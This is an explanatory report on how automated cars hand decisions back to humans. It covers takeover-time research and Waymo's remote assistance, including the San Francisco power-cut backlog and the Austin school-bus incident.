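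Only about half of the inputs changed what the car did. The software ignored vehicles more than 100 metres away, for instance, and assumed nobody would cross a solid line. Eleven of the 15 participants said the car's reaction was sometimes unclear, and nine found it annoying or confusing when nothing noticeable happened. Participants trusted the car no more with the function than without it, and some felt obliged to keep helping. One said, "If I start indicating all the time, it does not feel automated."

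The prototype can help with dangers that the software has not detected, because it doesn't depend on the car detecting its own uncertainty. But the driver has to be watching the traffic, so the method doesn't suit someone absorbed in a memory task or a film. A driver who wrongly marks a vehicle may cause the car to slow down or change lanes unnecessarily, which is likely to do less harm than wrongly approving an overtaking manoeuvre and sending the car towards oncoming traffic.

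## Handing the whole driving task back to the driver

An automated car that reaches its limits can issue a takeover request instead of asking the driver a question. Researchers have studied these requests far more than confirmation prompts. In a typical experiment, a participant reads or plays a game in a simulator while the car drives. An alert then warns of an obstacle or missing lane markings, and the simulator records when the participant first steers or brakes.

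### How quickly drivers respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defines takeover time as the time from the alert, or from the critical event if there is no alert, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button to take control. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different conditions. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

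Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, mostly because the situations differed. In one study, participants who had to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared took 0.87 seconds. In another, the alert counted down from 60 seconds, and participants took almost 20. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between how fast drivers can take over and how fast they want to. A driver with plenty of time may check the mirrors and adjust the seat first, so a long takeover time can mean that the driver is being careful.

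To isolate the effect of each condition, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same studies:

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic instead of none* | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with the hands free instead of no task | +0.29 s |
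| Takeover the driver could anticipate* | −0.54 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual alert alone* | −1.41 s |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

The one-second gain from practice suggests the overall average understates how long ordinary drivers would take. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same participants went through several conditions, often with several takeovers in an hour. A driver whose car rarely needs help would respond more like someone taking over for the first time. Age had no clear effect, even though some studies compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older drivers may make up for slower reactions by taking over more readily or by getting less absorbed in other tasks.

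Zhang and colleagues also built a statistical model that estimates each effect while holding the others constant. The model predicts the logarithm of the takeover time, so the effects multiply. It predicts 2.15 seconds for a driver who is watching a fixed screen, hears an alert and has at most eight seconds before a collision. Holding a device multiplies this by 1.26, and a time budget of 8 to 15 seconds multiplies it by 1.28. A driver with a phone in hand and ten seconds to respond would take about 3.5 seconds on average. Having to consider other road users as well multiplies this by 1.20, to 4.2 seconds.

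A safe design has to allow for slow drivers as well as average ones. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average times also had a wider spread, with a correlation of 0.82. The true averages are probably longer than the published ones, which leave out participants who didn't react. The researchers warn that their results can't establish a safe time budget, since a crash may result from a rare extreme case, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

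A newer meta-analysis of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* (Sekadakis and Yannis, 2025), also finds that alerts shorten takeover times and longer time budgets lengthen them. The effect of the time budget is small, at an estimated 1.8% per additional second. At that rate, a driver who gets ten seconds instead of five takes only about 9% longer to respond, which leaves most of the extra time for driving.

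The two meta-analyses disagree about urgency and traffic. Zhang and colleagues found that urgent situations shortened takeover times and other traffic lengthened them. Sekadakis and Yannis instead associate urgent requests with 36.7% longer times and heavier traffic with shorter ones, and suggest that drivers pay more attention in heavy traffic. But drivers also have more to check in heavy traffic before they act. In a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers without a side task took over in 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in heavy traffic. The net effect of traffic may depend on whether the driver was already watching it. The meta-analyses may disagree about urgency partly because they define it differently, since an alert can sound urgent when no collision is imminent.

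### How much warning drivers need

In takeover research, the time budget is the time the car would take at its current speed to reach its limit, such as a blocked lane. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that experimenters commonly give distracted drivers seven seconds. This may be too short, because Gold and colleagues found in an influential 2013 study that drivers with seven seconds still had a poor grasp of the situation around them.

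Researchers in the experiments that Liang and colleagues compared recommended giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds to take over. In most of the experiments, drivers used only a small part of that time before they first steered or braked. Liang and colleagues subtracted the typical takeover time from each recommended budget. The remainder, which they call the takeover buffer, averaged 6.0 seconds, compared with 2.65 seconds for the takeover itself. The driver needs this buffer to understand the situation and steer or brake without haste, and it also covers drivers who respond more slowly than expected.

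The two averages add up to a time budget of 8.65 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 120 metres in that time, which is further than the 100-metre sensor range that Colley and colleagues assumed for ORIAS. That range would give the driver 7.2 seconds at a constant 50 km/h, about the same as the budget that Gold and colleagues found inadequate. At 100 km/h, it would give 3.6 seconds. A limit known in advance, such as the end of a mapped motorway section, is much easier to announce in time than an object the car fails to recognise.

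Slow drivers could use up most of the seven seconds before doing anything, even if the average driver responds much sooner. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, young drivers who had been reading took 3.6 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8 seconds. A driver two standard deviations slower would take 7.2 seconds. The drivers in that experiment had no urgent reason to respond, so the same driver might respond faster to an obstacle.

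If the car asks the driver to take over long before the driver can see why, the driver may mistake the request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore expect takeovers to improve as the time budget rises above what the driver needs, then get worse as it becomes unnecessarily long. They derived this pattern by comparing studies qualitatively, so it doesn't give an exact best length.

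Weaver and DeLucia (2020) analysed 51 experiments in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* and found only weak evidence that short time budgets harm takeovers. They found clearer evidence that side tasks make takeovers worse, especially tasks that draw on the same resources as driving, such as reading, which competes with watching the road. Their findings may differ from those of Zhang and colleagues partly because they included different studies. Shi and Bengler (2022) point out that Weaver and DeLucia included only Level 3 systems, whereas Zhang and colleagues also included Level 2, where the driver is supposed to be watching the road.

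Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer. It could use sensors in the steering wheel and pedals, a camera that tracks the driver's gaze, and its own measurements of the traffic. A car could time confirmation prompts in the same way, asking earlier when the driver is looking at a phone. But if the car predicts that the driver needs ten seconds and first detects the problem seven seconds away, the prediction isn't enough, and the car has to slow down to gain time.

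### From the first movement to safe driving

A driver can grab the steering wheel before understanding why the alert sounded. Many experiments count a takeover as complete when the driver has turned the wheel by more than two degrees or pressed the brake pedal by more than 10%. Liang and colleagues prefer these thresholds to measuring when the hands reach the wheel, because crossing them indicates deliberate control. Earlier studies found that drivers take about the same time to get their hands and feet into position whatever the situation, possibly by reflex. But a driver who has turned the wheel two degrees may still be steering in the wrong direction.

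*The Identification of Non-Driving Activities with Associated Implication on the Take-Over Process* shows that drivers can have their hands on the wheel well before they bring the car back to safety. Participants received the alert after the car had drifted 1.5 metres off course. Those without a side task had their hands on the wheel after about 1.3 seconds but needed 4.2 seconds to return the car to a safe position. Those who had been watching a video needed 4.7 seconds, and those reading the news needed 5.0. The side tasks affected how long the car stayed in a dangerous position more than how far it strayed, as the largest deviation was about 2.8 metres with or without one.

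Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter takeover times go together with harder braking and steering, less steady lane keeping and a moderate increase in crashes. Danger may cause both the short times and the crashes, because it forces people to act quickly and harshly, so the finding doesn't mean that drivers would be safer if they waited. Still, a designer can't use a short takeover time as proof of a safe takeover.

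Drivers who stop steering lose something even if they keep watching the road. In a simulator study by Louw, Merat and Jamson, *Engaging with Highly Automated Driving*, 16 young drivers followed a car along a motorway. In some trials they drove manually, in others they watched the road while the car drove, and in others they read aloud from a tablet. After a minute, the car in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary vehicle 6.5 seconds ahead. If the automation was on, it switched off with a beep at the same moment.

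Nobody crashed, but participants began steering later and then swerved harder after automated driving than after manual driving, whether they had been watching the road or reading. Louw and colleagues conclude that actively controlling the car matters more than watching the road. Their participants repeated the scenario many times, which probably helped them avoid the obstacle, and a minute of automation is short compared with an ordinary motorway journey.

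Data from real roads show that the danger often keeps growing after the driver has taken over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars. They studied 2,031 cases in which the car was closing in on a vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. They measured danger by time to collision, the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. A car that is 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of four seconds.

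In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the minimum came about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off on average. A car at 50 km/h travels 17 metres in that time. The gap keeps shrinking until the driver brakes hard enough to stop it.

The gap was already closing, and the time to collision would probably have fallen further if the automation had stayed on and not braked, so these figures don't show that taking over made the situation worse. The drivers in Wang and Zhou's study mostly decided for themselves when to intervene. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, they had begun to act before the automation switched off, so they were further into their response than a driver who was watching a film until an alert sounded. The recordings come from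 cars fitted with openpilot, a driver-assistance system that owners can install themselves, and its users may not be typical drivers. In about two-thirds of the recordings, though, openpilot only logged the data while the manufacturer's system drove.

Wang and Zhou suggest that collision-avoidance systems should keep supporting the driver during the transfer. A driver who has just taken over has to think and brake at the same time.

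### Eyes on the road, but no action

At Level 2, the driver should already be watching the road when something goes wrong, but many aren't. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies, 19 of them on real roads, with 1,482 participants in total. They found that drivers were more likely to look away from the road and take up other activities when the car was steering and controlling its speed than when they drove themselves.

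Vasta and Biondi found no significant difference in mental workload between automated and manual driving. Some individual studies found higher workload with automation, and others found lower. They combined questionnaires, reaction tests and physiological measures such as heart rate, which often disagree, so their analysis could have missed a modest change. Automation may also fail to reduce workload because supervising a machine takes effort, and some drivers may use any spare mental capacity for other tasks.

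Car makers respond to wandering attention with reminders to watch the road or hold the wheel. Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested such reminders in three experiments with 106 drivers on a test track. Each driver supervised a car that drove almost perfectly for 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the driver had to avoid.

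The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. But 21 of 76 drivers, or 28%, still hit the object while looking at it, even though the researchers had explicitly told them about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. With only 76 drivers, the true share could plausibly lie between about 19% and 39%. Some people may also take more risks on a test track, or worry less about hitting a bag than about hitting a car.

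Victor and colleagues attribute this to an apparent expectation that the car would deal with the object. After half an hour of faultless driving, participants saw it but did not understand that they had to act. A camera that checks the driver's gaze would not have detected the problem. In the overtaking experiment at Ulm, most participants likewise looked at the road ahead, but many still approved a manoeuvre into oncoming traffic.

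A confirmation prompt could correct the driver's expectation in a way that a reminder to watch the road does not. A driver who is asked "Is this light green?" learns that the car is unsure and which object needs attention. This advantage shrinks if the car asks at every light, even when it is sure. Victor and colleagues go further and conclude that automation should either not rely on the driver at all or leave no doubt that the driver has to lead.

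### Showing the car's state before a request

A car could also show the driver at all times how close the automation is to its limit, so that a request does not come as a surprise. The driver could look up as soon as the limit was near. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers take over about half a second faster when they can anticipate the request, which gives some support to this idea.

*Supporting the changing driver's task* (Van den Beukel, van der Voort and Eger, 2016) cites two earlier studies, one in a simulator and one on the road, in which a continuous display of the system's state improved drivers' awareness of the situation. Other researchers had warned that a detailed display could clutter the dashboard and draw the driver's eyes away from the road.

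In a simulator experiment, van den Beukel and colleagues compared three ways of supporting a driver who supervises a partly automated car. The first gave only warning sounds. The second added a display behind the steering wheel that showed warnings and the system's status. The third used lights to direct the driver's attention outside the car and vibrated the seat when the driver needed to intervene.

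The lights helped participants detect hazards and improved their awareness in some of the scenarios. Neither the lights nor the display helped them intervene better than the warning sounds alone. Van den Beukel and colleagues suspect that the combination of signals in the third version annoyed participants when they had to act. They conclude that supervising and intervening need different kinds of support. Lights that point towards the hazard may have helped because participants could follow them without reading anything, while a status display requires a separate glance.

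The meta-analyses also found little benefit for the takeover itself. Zhang and colleagues found almost no effect on takeover time from peripheral lights showing the state of the car or its surroundings, or from alerts pointing towards the hazard. Weaver and DeLucia found no effect on takeover performance from the information displays tested up to 2020. Such displays might still help drivers choose the right manoeuvre, which takeover time does not measure.

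Showing the car's confidence in a particular reading, such as the colour of a traffic light, would give the driver more information than showing whether the automation is working. But the display would present the invented classifier's 180 most confident misreadings as almost certain, reassuring the driver just when the car is about to make a mistake. A display that only warned of low confidence would not prevent these mistakes either, but it would reassure the driver less actively.

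According to research that van den Beukel and colleagues cite, drivers perceive a signal as more urgent as it changes from green through yellow to red, and the change adds little annoyance. However, these colours would be a bad way to show how confident the car is about a traffic light, because a green symbol on the dashboard could mean that the car is confident the light is red.

### Whether a small question is easier

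The argument for confirmation prompts depends on the assumption that answering a question is easier than taking over. Researchers have studied takeovers and prompts separately and have not tested this assumption directly. Zhang and colleagues included only studies in which the driver took manual control, while the Ulm experiments with signs timed only answers. To compare the two directly, researchers would need to put similar drivers in the same situation, ask one group to answer a question and the other to take over, and measure the safety of the whole encounter. Brand and colleagues came closer than most but compared only participants' preferences.

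Speed does not appear to be the main advantage of asking a question. Participants took 4.0 seconds to choose a label in the CooperationCaptcha experiment, where they had been playing a phone game, and 5.9 seconds to name a sign with ORIAS. Zhang and colleagues' model predicts 3.5 seconds for a takeover by a driver with a phone in hand and a similar time budget. This comparison favors takeovers, because a takeover has only begun when the driver first steers or brakes, whereas an answer is complete when the driver gives it. A better comparison is the 4.2 to 5.0 seconds that drivers needed to bring a drifting car back to safety, which is close to the time they took to choose a label.

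The experiment by Louw and colleagues suggests that the hard part of a takeover is resuming control, rather than recognising a simple object. In some trials, the colour of a stationary vehicle told participants whether to pass it on the left or the right. They followed this rule correctly in 98% to 100% of cases, and it did not significantly delay their first steering movement. The delay came from having been out of control of the car. If this also holds for traffic lights, asking drivers to name the light's colour would give them a task they do well and avoid a sudden return to control, which they handle badly. But the participants knew the rule in advance and could hardly overlook the vehicle, whereas a distant traffic light in low sun would be much harder to read.

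The effort a question saves also depends on how the driver answers. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that moving the arms from another task to the steering wheel takes longer than perceiving and understanding the alert. A driver holding a phone may also have to put it down to tap a touchscreen, in which case the question saves little movement. A spoken answer doesn't require free hands, but it tends to take longer.

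The clearer advantage of asking the driver a question is that the car can brake while it waits and reject an answer that contradicts its sensors. A takeover removes both safeguards unless the car keeps some control afterwards. But a takeover also lets the driver correct a mistake at any moment by steering or braking. To correct a wrong answer, the driver has to notice the mistake and find a way to withdraw the answer.

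A car can also hand over only part of the control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 24 drivers in a simulator, who could correct an automated car that repeatedly steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. In one version, the driver and the car turned the steering wheel together, and each could sense the other's force. In the other, the car yielded completely as soon as the driver applied a small force, and resumed steering after the driver had relaxed for more than a second. Drivers felt less in control when the car resisted them or its goals seemed to differ from theirs. They liked gentle guidance that matched their own intentions. George and colleagues treat these results as preliminary. Participants could only steer, because the simulator kept the speed fixed.

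Designers may want to combine the two requests, as Walch and colleagues did for a broken-down car, so that the car requests a takeover if nobody answers its question. But waiting for an answer uses up time the driver needs to take over. At 50 km/h, a car that waits until the last point where it can still brake gently is 39 metres from the object. If it requested a takeover there and kept its speed, a driver with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds would first touch the controls about one metre before the object. ORIAS avoids this problem by stopping the car before asking the driver to take over.

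## Waymo's requests for confirmation during the San Francisco power cut

Driverless taxis far outnumber the remote assistants who answer their questions, which works as long as few cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across San Francisco. So many Waymo cars sent confirmation requests that some stood waiting for an answer at junctions where the lights were out.

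### What the assistant sees and answers

When a Waymo car sends a request, the company's system assigns it to an available assistant certified for that type of question. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the assistant can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras and see a 3D picture of what the software perceives. The assistant can also rewind the video, which should help with a flashing signal or a vehicle that has just moved out of view. But unlike a driver, an assistant can't check a washed-out image by looking through the windscreen.

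In a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), Waymo says its assistants' tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The assistants answer a request, usually within seconds, then return to a pool to wait for the next one, rather than watching particular cars. A specialised team in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing.

The car's software keeps trying to resolve a request while it waits for an answer, and Waymo says it resolves the vast majority before an assistant responds. It sends some requests only as an extra check, when it could have proceeded confidently by itself. The software also decides whether and when to follow an assistant's advice. In one example from Waymo, a car delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

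Applicants for assistant jobs must pass a colour blindness test. Waymo measures assistants' correctness and handling time, and suspends their certification as soon as they make a mistake. Measuring both is sensible because a car may be left standing in traffic while it waits for an answer, but rushing may lead to mistakes. Waymo has not published results for either measure.

The signal between car and assistant typically takes about 150 milliseconds each way for US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A car at 50 km/h travels about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds. Waymo says assistants answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time they spend thinking. Waiting for a free assistant can therefore delay a car stopped at a junction far more than the assistant's distance from it does.

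### What companies disclosed to the US Senate

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles request help and who answers. None disclosed the frequency, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's comparison of their replies. Axios reported the findings on 31 March 2026 in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

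| Company | Location of assistants | One-way delay | Can an assistant move the vehicle directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | Only at 2 mph, to clear a lane on a fast road; never used outside training |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Undisclosed | Yes, at up to 10 mph as a last resort |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | No |
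| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas, Pennsylvania | Undisclosed | No |

Markey's office criticised Waymo for being the only company with assistants overseas, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. It also argued that delays of several hundred milliseconds could make advice out of date. The research it cites, which puts the danger level at 300 milliseconds, is about remote driving, and the office acknowledges that no study or federal standard has set a limit for remote assistance. The office doubts the companies' assurance that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, because a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information.

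Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time, half of them in the Philippines, for a fleet of some 3,000 cars, or about one assistant for every 43 cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the cars drive more than four million miles a week. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 assistants working around the clock without pause could answer about 1.4 million requests a week, or about one for every three miles driven. The real rate is presumably much lower, but the staffing figures don't show by how much.

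Waymo calls the request rate a trade secret. It also says that requests per mile have fallen, and argues that the raw number means little because the cars resolve most requests themselves. That argument is reasonable, since a question that the car withdraws after a second burdens nobody. But Waymo could avoid the problem by publishing only the number of requests that assistants answered and how long the cars waited.

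In a rare disclosure about its requests, Motional said unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, which it attributes to better software. These are shares of the total, so they don't show whether its cars request help less often overall.

Zoox says it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if they cannot keep up, brings in more of them, moves requests to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. Aurora says its trucks must remain safe if nobody answers, for instance by pulling off the motorway, but a taxi at a crowded city junction may have nowhere to pull over.

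### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

Fortune reported that a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the company's customers in San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to proceed. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the company's passenger service, that the cars wait until an assistant has dealt with the request. The default is therefore to stay put, with no time limit.

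Waymo's account and SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, together give this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Signals begin to go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable problems, according to the company |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arrive at the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
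| About 3 pm | Waymo begins returning cars to depots because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual number |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking the way to a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
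| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of problems than at any other time that day |

The car at the substation was in the way more than two hours before the surge in requests, so the backlog can't explain every obstruction that day. The worst hours for the city also came after Waymo stopped offering rides. Cars already out still had to park or drive back, and some probably met more dark signals on the way.

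Experts first suspected that the power cut had broken the mobile connection between the cars and their assistants, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Three days after the power cut, Waymo gave a different explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. It said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but a spike in confirmation requests had created a backlog and delayed the answers.

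The 7,000 crossings show that the software could usually deal with a dark signal, but not how long the cars waited first. A car that stood at a junction for ten minutes and then drove on would presumably count as a successful crossing.

According to Waymo's later filing, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help, an average of almost two per car. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, which leaves up to 64 stops that ended with someone retrieving the car. Waymo cautions that some stops had other causes, such as congestion, and that it can't always tell from its records whether a car really needed help.

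The city identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one bus or tram lost 41 minutes. The city thinks these figures are too low, because its staff were busy with more urgent work than recording stuck taxis. It also says it can't fully distinguish the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

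Emergency workers who wanted a car moved also had to wait for a person. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that Waymo later attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests. The mayor eventually texted the locations of stuck cars to Waymo's co-chief executive, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

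### How a backlog grows

A hypothetical fleet of 800 cars has 20 assistants, who each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 2,400 requests an hour. If each car asks once an hour on an ordinary day, the assistants receive 800 requests an hour and are busy a third of the time. If each car asks six times an hour during a power cut, they receive 4,800 requests an hour, twice as many as they can answer, and the backlog grows by 40 requests a minute.

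The backlog grows more slowly as more cars get stuck, because a car waiting at one junction can't reach the next one and send another request. Once 400 cars are waiting, the other 400 send 2,400 requests an hour, which is the most the assistants can handle. The backlog stays at that level until the power returns or the company intervenes. Half the fleet is then standing still at any moment, and each car waits about ten minutes for an answer that takes 30 seconds to give.

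The backlog also builds up quickly, with about 250 cars waiting after ten minutes and 380 after half an hour. If a company takes an hour to notice the problem and suspend its service, the backlog is already at its worst by then. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests began to surge.

A real backlog could be worse, because the invented cars don't get in each other's way, whereas Smith reports in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some Waymo cars were blocking others. An assistant might first answer the car at the back of a jam, which can't move until the one in front does. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays much longer than the shortage of assistants alone would. He presents this as speculation about Waymo, based on problems he has seen elsewhere in the industry.

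### Why averages mislead

Waymo says it tracks requests by city and time of day, along with projected trips and mileage, to make sure it has enough assistants. This planning works when cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a badly parked lorry or a closed lane, because these problems rarely affect a whole fleet at once.

The 800 hypothetical cars send about 13 requests a minute on an ordinary day. If the requests are independent, the number will be between about 6 and 21 in most minutes, far below the 40 that the assistants can handle. In about one minute out of 85, a fleet of 80 cars with two assistants would receive more requests than the assistants could handle. A large fleet therefore has steadier demand relative to its size, and its managers might reasonably conclude that they need fewer assistants per car.

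If the company cut the number of assistants from 20 to ten, the ten would be busy two-thirds of the time on an ordinary day, and cars would rarely wait long. In the power cut, though, they could answer only 1,200 requests an hour. The backlog would grow until 600 of the 800 cars were standing still, each waiting about half an hour. The company could not have predicted this from its ordinary records.

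A power cut gives every car in the area the same reason to ask for confirmation at the same time, so a larger fleet sends more requests at once instead of spreading them out. Waymo acknowledges that it set its confirmation rules during its early deployment and says they had worked in smaller power cuts. The rules proved inadequate when a large power cut affected a large fleet.

The same reasoning applies to other events that affect many cars at once, such as an earthquake, a flood or a software update that makes every car request confirmation about the same kind of sign. It does not apply in the same way to drivers answering their own cars, because 800 cars asking about dark signals at the same moment would have 800 drivers there to answer.

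Waymo's actual backlog is harder to explain than the invented one. At 30 seconds per request, 70 assistants could have answered 8,400 requests an hour, enough to confirm all 7,000 crossings. Waymo may have had fewer assistants working in December than in February, when it gave the figure of 70, and some would have been busy with other cities or not certified for these requests. Answers may also have taken much longer than 30 seconds in chaotic traffic, or cars may have asked more than once at the same junction. Waymo's filing doesn't include the number of requests or the response times, so outsiders can't tell which of these factors mattered most.

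### Asking less often

Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that its staff can respond sooner. The company can also mark a region as having a blackout and send this information to cars there, which then make fewer requests. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo told city supervisors that it had also improved its staffing for major incidents, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

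In the invented example, halving the requests from six to three per car would reduce the total to 2,400 an hour, about what the 20 assistants can handle. Without that cut, the company would have to find 20 more trained people within minutes. Asking fewer questions is therefore the more practical response to a sudden surge, provided the cars can do without the answers.

A car that knows a whole district has lost power has less need to ask some of its questions. A signal may look dark because it has no power or because the camera has failed to detect a lit lamp, and a known blackout makes the first explanation much more likely. But the car still has to judge for itself whether cross traffic will stop.

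Asking for fewer confirmations makes the cars less safe if assistants would sometimes have stopped one from entering a junction at the wrong moment. In that case, Waymo has given up some protection to block fewer streets. If assistants nearly always said yes, the requests mostly delayed traffic. Waymo's public accounts of the power cut don't include the share of requests that assistants refused.

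William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance. He told the San Francisco Chronicle (in an article also carried by Mass Transit) that the cars could have avoided the jams if they had been allowed to proceed without the extra check. This is plausible for many dark signals, given the 7,000 crossings, but skipping the check would not have helped where a car's uncertainty was justified.

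Koopman blamed Waymo's management of the fleet. He told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, but that the company could not handle so many cars needing help at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having problems. Smart Cities Dive reported that he had also called the failure "entirely foreseeable".

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, she and Koopman call for extra permit conditions for fleets above a certain size. The queue of confirmation requests supports this idea, because a small fleet can pass every ordinary test without showing what would happen to a large fleet when one event affects many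 cars at once.

Smith objects to pausing as the default action. He argues that a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 rather than Level 4. Stopping was cautious in that it prevented Waymo's cars from driving into cross traffic, but the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late shows that a false stop can endanger people outside the car.

### The response from regulators

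California's Department of Motor Vehicles and its Public Utilities Commission said they were looking into the events. At a commission conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo refused to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios's *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the number three weeks later but still claimed confidentiality for its regular reports on such stops. It also told the commission that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues that needed new rules in that proceeding.

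San Francisco disagreed and asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with the size of their fleets, and to test those plans in exercises with local agencies. It also wants the number, length and location of stops to be public. Without the locations, the city can't check whether cars tend to get stuck near fire stations or on ambulance routes.

At the March hearing, Waymo apologised for the disruption. The company and the city agreed that operators rely too heavily on first responders to move disabled cars. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, said that the location of its assistants had not contributed to the delays and that the company could add more assistants to meet demand.

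At the end of March, Senator Edward J. Markey's office announced planned legislation on remote assistants' location and qualifications, signal delay, and reporting. Limits on location and delay would do little about a backlog of requests. Moving an assistant from Manila to Michigan might save a tenth of a second each way, while cars in San Francisco stood still for minutes. Reporting requirements could help more if they covered how long cars wait at the busiest times.

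Bilal Mahmood, a city supervisor who had called on Waymo to explain why its taxis were stranded in December, later submitted a letter of inquiry about a 4 July traffic breakdown, according to KQED.

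## Wrong answers from Waymo's remote assistants

During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars blocked streets because answers from remote assistants came late. About three weeks later, in Austin, Texas, a remote assistant gave a car a wrong answer, and the car drove past a school bus that was picking up children.

### A wrong "No" in Austin

The fullest account comes from the NTSB, which published preliminary findings in March 2026 and warns that they may change. At about 7:55 am on 12 January, in daylight and clear weather, a school bus heading west stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the hinged stop signs on the driver's side, were out. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no central divider, so drivers in both directions had to stop.

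A Waymo car with nobody inside was heading east, in the through lane nearer the centre. Video shows that it was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Six vehicles, including the Waymo car itself, then passed the bus:

| Order | Vehicle | Lane | When it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Three passenger vehicles | Left westbound lane, next to the bus | After the Waymo car had stopped |
| 4 | A passenger vehicle | Right eastbound lane, next to the Waymo car | Before the assistant answered |
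| 5 | The Waymo car | Left eastbound lane | After the assistant answered "No" |
| 6 | A passenger vehicle | Behind the Waymo car | After the Waymo car set off |

After it stopped, the Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, without a crash.

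The NTSB does not specify whether the car asked before or after the first three vehicles went by. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reports that the passing vehicles prompted the question, but the NTSB does not say this. If the passing vehicles did prompt it, the software had recognised the bus well enough to stop and then became less certain because human drivers were breaking the law. If the car asked as soon as it stopped, the software was probably uncertain about the bus itself, or the question was a routine check.

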